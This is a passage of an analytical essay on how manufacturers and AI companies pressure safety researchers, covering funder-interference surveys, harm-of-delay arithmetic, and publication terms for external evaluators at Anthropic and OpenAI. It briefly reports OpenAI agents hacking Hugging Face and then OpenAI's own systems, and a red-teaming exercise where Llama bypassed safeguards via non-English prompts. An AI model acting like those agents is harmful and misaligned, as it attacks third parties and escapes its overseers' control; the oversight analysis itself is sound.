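| McCrabb and colleagues | Mostly government | 50% | 18%, in one trial | 9–59% |
| Addiction researchers | All kinds | 34% | 36%, at any time | 12–78% |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Companies | 40% | 4%, delay in one trial | 2–62% |

The true figures are unlikely to be near either end of these ranges, but the 4 percent for companies is probably too low. It covers only delays, and in 83 percent of the 200 trials Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed, the lead academic author had other financial ties to the funder. Their survey covered only trials published in leading medical journals, and the survey by McCrabb and colleagues also started from published papers, so neither could include a trial that a funder had kept entirely unpublished.

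I roughly estimate that funders apply pressure in between a few percent and a fifth of the studies they pay for, and companies do not seem clearly worse than governments. This estimate covers only part of the problem, because all four surveys covered pressure from funders, and many of the manufacturers that threatened journals or sued scientists had not funded the study. I know of no survey that gives a rate for those manufacturers.

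The nearest substitute is a review, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food*, which found intimidation in all three sectors. Its sources most often described public attempts to discredit people, followed by legal threats and action, complaints, and freedom of information requests. But more than 60 percent of the review's 64 sources documented the tobacco sector, according to Tobacco Tactics' *New TCRG review on intimidation of researchers and advocates*. The ranking therefore reflects which tactics people have written about, mostly in the tobacco industry.

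### What scientists inside US agencies report

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) presents the group's tenth survey of American government scientists. The group has campaigned for decades to protect these scientists from interference, and it used the results to argue for a new law.

A survey sent to 46,616 scientists at six agencies in autumn 2022 received 1,828 responses (3.9 percent). Of those who answered, 35 percent said political interests hindered their agency's ability to make science-based decisions, and 30 percent said the same of business interests. About a quarter said someone had asked or told them to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work.

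PEER, another group that defends public employees, doubted that such a small, self-selected response was representative. At the FDA, for example, 35 percent of the scientists who answered complained about business interests, but that was only 83 people, and the response rate implies that about 12,000 had received the survey. Scientists with a grievance have more reason to answer, although some may stay silent because they fear for their jobs.

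An earlier survey in the same series had a slightly higher response rate. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the survey went to 63,248 addresses at 16 agencies in 2018 and drew 4,211 responses (6.7 percent), with rates ranging from 2 to 19 percent by agency. Some of the mailing lists included staff who were not scientists, so the response rate among scientists was probably a bit higher. Goldman and colleagues caution that the results are not representative.

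Changes over time may be more informative than any single percentage, if similar people reply each time. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the share of respondents who said business interests hindered science-based decisions fell from 75 percent in 2018 to 45 percent in 2022, after a change of president. At the FDA, the share barely changed, from 36 to 35 percent. This suggests that an agency's leaders affect how much influence business interests have. CPSC's uneven use of warnings also suggested this.

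Even if every scientist had responded, the surveys would not show how often companies suppress findings, because they had no question about it. A scientist who agreed that business interests hinder decisions might have been thinking of a manufacturer that blocked a study, or of officials who gave more weight to an industry's costs than the scientist would have.

### What lists of corporate tactics can show

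Other researchers have studied documents, many of which became public through lawsuits. Legg and colleagues reviewed published studies of such documents and sorted corporate behaviour into 19 strategies. One strategy, controlling how unfavourable science is reported or suppressing its publication, appeared in all eight sectors they examined. That strategy covers companies' own research as well as outsiders', so the finding does not show that all eight sectors suppressed independent evaluations.

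*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) compares the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the weedkiller maker Syngenta, and a think tank that disputed climate science. It lists 28 tactics. Four of the five hid information that hurt their case, and all five attacked the design of unwelcome studies.

These lists are useful to anyone drafting a contract or a journal policy because they show that a tactic exists and that unrelated industries have used it, but they can't show how common it is. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose their five cases because other people had already documented them well, and they counted tactics that an organisation had only planned. To work out a rate, we would also need to know how many companies received bad news and did nothing improper, which neither team set out to count.

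The number of strategies found in an industry also depends on how many of its documents have become public. Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in the tobacco industry but only ten in gambling. They warn that a lack of evidence for a strategy does not mean a company behaved well, because lawsuits have exposed far more of the tobacco industry's files. A young industry will therefore tend to look cleaner than an old one until lawsuits expose its documents too.

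Goldberg and Vandenberg go too far when they argue that the five tactics common to all their cases are the most effective. Organisations might use a tactic widely because it is cheap. Labelling a criticism "attack study design" also doesn't settle whether it was unfair. They define this tactic as stressing flaws that barely affect the result, but deciding whether a flaw is minor requires judging the science. Dorel's complaint about the car seat paper could have looked like this tactic until the researchers redid the analysis.

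To measure how often manufacturers apply pressure, researchers would start with a complete list of evaluations, as earlier researchers did with trial protocols when they counted publication clauses. They would register independent evaluations before anyone knew the results, then ask every evaluator at fixed intervals whether the manufacturer had contacted them and what it wanted.

### Estimating the cost of a delay

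The harm from a delayed safety finding depends on three things:

*extra injuries = people exposed per month × excess risk per person per month × months of delay caused by the pressure*

Suppose a product has 200,000 users and causes one extra serious injury a month per 100,000 users, or two a month in total. A university finds the danger, and its paper comes out 12 months later, after a long fight with the manufacturer. The estimate of how many injuries the fight caused depends on how much of that year we attribute to it.

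| What happened during the 12 months | Months caused by pressure | Extra injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The company's threats caused the whole delay | 12 | 24 |
| Peer review would have taken five months anyway | 7 | 14 |
| The company also found a real error, which took four months to fix | 3 | 6 |

These figures assume everyone would have stopped using the product as soon as the paper appeared. If only half had stopped, each figure in the last column would halve.

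The number of users can come from sales records. The excess risk is harder to estimate, and early estimates can be very uncertain, as with diesel exhaust, but later studies can narrow the range. The months of delay are the hardest to establish because they depend on when the finding would have come out if the company had not interfered, which no later study can observe.

Delays also overlap, so a 90-day legal hold adds nothing if the paper spends those 90 days in peer review. But authors who expect trouble may spend months on extra checks before submitting, and those months would not appear in any record of the dispute. The harm can also end early if someone else reports the danger first, as Merck did with Vioxx. An estimate of the harm should therefore give a range and list the months of delay attributed to the company. Newspapers put the cost of the Synthroid delay at $2 billion without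 doing either.

### Estimating the cost of a false alarm

The same method works for a false alarm:

*extra injuries = people who stop using the product × added risk of what they do instead × months until the correction takes effect*

Suppose the finding about the invented product was wrong, and half of the users, 100,000 people, switch to a product that causes one extra injury a month for every 200,000 users. If the correction takes four months to reach them, the false alarm causes two extra injuries, and the manufacturer loses four months of sales to those customers.

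False alarms are easier to measure than delays, because the dates of the report and the correction are public. Simonsohn, for example, used auction prices to track the effect of the mistaken car seat ratings. A manufacturer can also add up its lost sales, whereas people hurt during a delay may never learn that there was an unpublished warning. In a dispute over publication, the company can therefore often estimate its losses more firmly than anyone can estimate the harm from delay, even when the delay does more harm.

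Together, the two estimates give a rough limit on how long a manufacturer's hearing should last. Suppose there are 100 findings like the one above, ten of them false, and half of the users respond to each report. Holding every finding for a month would delay 90 true warnings, leading to one injury each. If the hearings caught all ten false alarms, they would prevent 20 injuries. On these numbers, a hearing does more good than harm only if it takes less than about a week.

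How long the hearing should be depends on the product. A longer hearing makes sense if the likely alternative is much more dangerous, as when a frightened parent stops using a car seat altogether, or if a mistake would ruin people who did nothing wrong, such as the Spanish cucumber growers. A shorter one makes sense if the danger is severe and users can easily avoid it.

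## Publication terms for evaluators working inside AI companies

A university can buy a glucose meter or a car seat and test it, but it has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased AI model, which the company's own staff may already be using. Outsiders also have to ask the company for records of what a model did during training and what employees wrote to each other after it misbehaved.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has tested both companies' models for years and now works inside both.

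### What only the company can supply

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI.

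Outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and short deadlines, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn can make their tests less rigorous. Brundage (2026) argues more broadly that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

AI companies have less financial leverage over METR than a drug company has over the researchers running a trial it sponsors. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results.

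A company's stronger means of pressure is deciding whether to invite an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost".

An evaluator may soften a report even if nobody at the company threatens them or asks them to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator hopes to do ten more assessments at a company and thinks one harsh sentence would raise the chance of never being invited back by five percentage points. By including the sentence, the evaluator would lose half an assessment on average, so a sensible evaluator may cut it if it adds little to the findings. METR has described making judgment calls of roughly this kind. A contract that guarantees the right to publish does not remove the incentive.

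### The dispute over control

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with external evaluators, which drug companies seldom do with their own contracts. The terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) let evaluators publish research only after submitting it for "review and approval in writing". Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator discovered by using those models. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential.

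This gave OpenAI a veto over publication, much like the one in the contract Betty Dong signed. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed several it had approved, including a METR report on GPT-5. The excerpts do not show whether it ever refused one, and an evaluator that was refused might have been unable to tell anyone.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. One of those people said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

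According to these sources, the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They were considering having employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

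These replies confirm much of the story. Anthropic acknowledged a veto over newcomers, and OpenAI's denial covered the full text but not every part of it. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because METR studied four competitors in the same month and its staff cannot forget what they saw at one company when they move to the next. But a rule against working at two companies would do harm, because few organisations can do this work and the rule would stop evaluators from comparing companies, which is one of the most useful things an outsider can do.

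### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. As Reuters described them, they sort evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

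METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can remove certain categories of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says these include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

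SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This arrangement gives the evaluator with the weakest right to publish the most to gain from pleasing the company, though a company can reasonably want to see how a new partner handles secrets before trusting it with more.

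According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their independence, because a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot refuse to have them back.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

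Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR had proposed a broader survey, and it and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment.

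Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this sounded much like contract work for OpenAI. Of the four, Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation.

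Apollo has published the most detail about what it can release. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can also publicly describe the terms and limits of its work, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Being able to disclose these terms is by itself a large improvement on a contract whose terms were confidential.

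The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo cannot publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an *attestation*. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Under OpenAI's rule, the company decides whether an evaluator can publish an employee's remark that no document supports, so it can block one that is true but unwelcome. There is a fair case for the rule, because an engineer may misremember or guess about another team's work, and readers would take the remark as the company's position. But an evaluator could handle that risk as a journalist does, by looking for a second source and printing the company's denial.

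OpenAI also chooses which employees talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee would have to let the company know before sharing a safety concern.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries NPR's story, contrasts this with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

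The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise, which is a fair standard to judge them by. They are still better than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, and no law required the company to sign them.

### One finding under each set of terms

Suppose a company's public safety report claims that its staff check most of the code its AI writes. An engineer tells an evaluator that this is untrue, and an internal log shows that staff check 20 percent. The adverse finding is that the public claim is false, and the company treats the 20 percent figure as confidential.

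The table includes the terms of METR's May 2026 report on four companies. Under those terms, each company got a week's notice of the draft but had no right to approve it.

| Terms | Can the evaluator publish the conclusion? | What happens to the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Only if OpenAI approves | Stays secret unless OpenAI agrees |
| Anthropic, first tier | Only if Anthropic approves | Anthropic decides |
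| Anthropic, second and third tiers | Yes | Anthropic may remove it if the terms allow; the evaluator may object publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Yes, within the agreed scope | OpenAI may ask to remove it; Apollo may explain the effect |
| METR's May 2026 report | Yes, unless the company has left the project | The company may remove it; METR notes this if it thinks the removal highly relevant |

The last three rows differ in how easily the evaluator could get the log, though their terms look similar. METR, in Anthropic's third tier, could probably look for it directly. An evaluator in the second tier would depend on Anthropic to supply it. Apollo will assess four agreed claims, all about whether models subvert their developers' control. None concerns who checks the code, so Apollo would probably never see the log.

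That would leave the engineer's remark. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

In METR's May project, any participating company could also leave without explanation at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. It would see a private report of METR's findings before deciding whether to give that approval. If it left at that stage, readers would not learn that it had taken part. The four companies named in the public report stayed, but readers cannot tell whether another company left, and one with a very damaging log would have had good reason to.

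Readers would lose very little if the exact figure were redacted here, because the evaluator could still write that staff check "well under half" of the code. Removing a number does much more damage when the finding is the size of an effect.

### The Hugging Face report

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

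OpenAI set the scope of the review, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described as the week of 7 to 13 July. METR's report gives the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records the researchers read came from the July week. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation of the affair, and its plans to prevent another.

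Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. The same day, OpenAI published its own account of the whole two months, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check.

The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they flagged gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back to fill them. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during that time, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but they also show how misleading the planned two-day inquiry could have been, even if everyone had acted in good faith.

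OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

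In a footnote, the researchers wrote that they had been aware their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their conclusions. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

METR similarly admitted in its May report that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend, whatever the company thinks. Avoiding comparisons is more troubling, because readers would want to know if one company was much less careful than the others.

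These admissions are the best evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write, but they do not show that METR hid anything serious. The public learned from the Hugging Face report that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a disclosure OpenAI probably did not welcome. METR also did not have to write the footnotes, and an evaluator that had hidden a major finding would have been unlikely to draw attention to the pressure.

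The publication terms were tighter for a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. The reviewers, METR and Redwood, agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR has published blunt criticism of Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence.

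METR prepared a second version of the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It published both versions and told readers to consult the original. In a review that March of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) had also assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and the reasons for them.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had given it internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

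METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. He said METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his own. He accepted that removing so much made METR's work harder to check. But he said that exactly what was speeding up the research was commercially sensitive, and that revealing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the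 question.

The second reason has no real equivalent in the older cases. A report that a treadmill can trap a child does not help anyone build a more dangerous treadmill, but a list of the methods that doubled a company's rate of progress might well help a competitor do the same. The argument has merit, but it comes from the company that profits most from the secrecy, and it could justify withholding almost anything that explains why AI is advancing quickly.

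These redactions were harmful because the size of the acceleration was the finding. METR could not publish its more detailed estimates. Its own team disagreed somewhat and was uncertain about the result, and outside experts cannot tell who was right. To reduce the problem without publishing a roadmap, Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report in confidence and state whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

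METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report shows that METR is free to publish its conclusions, since Anthropic could not have welcomed the criticism shortly before selling shares to the public. The main finding is weaker evidence of this freedom, because investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how Anthropic will apply its new terms. The reported categories for redaction in the third tier do not include information that would help competitors, although they may be only examples. The first embedded report that depends on a commercially valuable number will show how narrow the categories are.

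### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with full access to documents still needs employees who will explain them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

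The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The accounts are partly compatible, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that company policy did not allow. Outsiders cannot judge whether he did without seeing what he sent and knowing how clear the policy was. The timing, about six weeks after the Hugging Face report, fits the researchers' account but does not prove it.

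Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators, and the November rules on approved contacts add to it. A company could limit the damage by telling its staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

Balesni later criticised the access that OpenAI was offering. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he said he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He said nobody had a good answer. Korbak thought the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. Both have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but they knew the negotiations better than most of its critics.

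### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms among themselves, which would make it harder for a company to reject a strict evaluator in favour of a pliable one. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published an open letter. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

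1. Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
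4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, including by suing, and funding continues after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one.

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the fifth condition, while OpenAI's list of approved contacts is hard to reconcile with it. The third condition is less demanding than it looks, because Anthropic could have defended its November redactions under "intellectual property" and perhaps "public safety". The letter also does not make clear whether "time-limited" means that the company must decide quickly or that the removed passages must eventually be published. The second reading would help much more, because a commercial secret about AI may be worth little after two years.

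The fourth condition deals most directly with dependence on access, but it is the hardest to enforce. A company can decline to renew an agreement for many innocent reasons, and an evaluator could rarely prove that an unflattering report was the cause. Several signatories lead organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in companies admitting more evaluators.

The letter points to a longer standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks it makes evaluators look more independent than they are.

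Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the funding and staff of the forum's members. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applied METR's own test, under which a conflict of interest exists if a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in an assessment after learning the details. He thought many people would, as they would if investors in oil companies funded those companies' inspectors.

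People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, so he read it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has large gaps:

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company, or its direct competitors, at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous four years.
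- The standard rules out financial control by the company under evaluation, but not by a competitor. Evaluators do have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, for example, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping an evaluation.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A member of the team was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the question didn't cover job talks. METR did not hide the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is its own disclosures page. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which would cover most of his examples if evaluators read it honestly. But a checklist is supposed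 to reveal conflicts that people would rather not mention, and a question about employment in the past few years and any pending offers would add only one line.

The influence of funding is harder to judge. A donor's shares in an AI company do not show that an evaluator softened any particular finding, and METR's record of criticising Anthropic is some evidence that METR has not done so. Nearly everyone with the skills to assess these models has worked with the companies or taken money from their investors. Excluding them all would leave very few evaluators, so it seems more realistic to require full disclosure and ban evaluators from assessing a company while negotiating a job there.

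Better disclosure would not solve the last problem on Bak-Coleman's list, because METR has already disclosed that it worries about future invitations and it still needs them. The forum can set conditions for its members, but Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators to admit and how long they stay.

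## AI evaluations by governments and by researchers without company access

Governments also test AI models, and some researchers test them using only an ordinary account. AI companies have less influence over these two groups than over the evaluators they invite. They still have some, because most government testing is voluntary for the company and a company can close a researcher's account.

### Who decides what government testers publish

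The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

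US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but it doesn't stop CAISI from publishing its conclusions. In late 2024 CAISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hack and less reliable than some American ones (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

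In June 2026 White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing in private. Five months later it still had not resumed publication, and two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics told the news agency that findings could be softened to please the industry, but did not point to a case where this had happened.

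There is no public evidence that an AI company asked for the halt. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve CAISI's power and give it more resources. That doesn't prove OpenAI wanted the reports published, since it may have preferred being tested by CAISI, which it knew, to being tested by an unfamiliar security agency.

The rules for the new testing are also secret. The June order asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that leading AI companies agreed in August to a framework for this testing, which the administration did not plan to publish. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, a very partial disclosure according to Marcus's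 *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite agreeing to a settlement on disclosure, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what rules, if any, the framework has on publishing results.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so ministers are ultimately responsible for what it releases. Its stated policy is to publish a selection of results and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive information. Many of its findings first reach the public in *system cards*, the reports that developers issue with new models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found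 by AISI and none found by CAISI. Releasing findings in system cards makes them public quickly, but it leaves the manufacturer to describe the faults in its own product.

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI can still test a model once it goes on public sale, but it could not do that with Mythos 5.1, which went only to approved partners in the United States.

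The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself or through appointed experts, and it can fine a company that refuses access. It must protect trade secrets and source code, and the Act does not require it to publish the results. A researcher could request a copy of an evaluation under the EU access law that opened up drug trial reports. The courts made drug companies explain exactly how disclosure would hurt them and might ask the same of an AI company, though this is conjecture. The Commission could also refuse the request on the ground that release would harm an investigation.

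### The study NIST did not publish

NIST had already left one AI study unpublished before the 2026 halt. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a two-day *red-teaming* exercise at a security conference in Virginia, in which about 40 researchers acted as attackers to find weaknesses in several AI systems. The systems included Meta's Llama model and software from three smaller companies. The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave instructions for joining a terrorist group when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

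The participants wrote a report, but NIST never released it. WIRED first reported this in August 2025. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises the account of WIRED's sources, who said NIST held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. One participant suspected that hostility to diversity topics was the reason, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never appeared and hints at the reason by mentioning the timing, January 2025.

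None of these accounts includes a claim that a company was to blame. Representatives of the tested companies attended the exercise, so they knew about the flaws and had a motive to keep them quiet, but that is not evidence that they asked NIST to withhold the results. The case looks more like David Graham's at the FDA, where managers held back a study for reasons of their own. Withholding the results still deprived other testers of useful information, including the finding that some categories in NIST's own AI risk guidance, which the exercise also tested, were too vague to use.

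### What the White House accord and the bills require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

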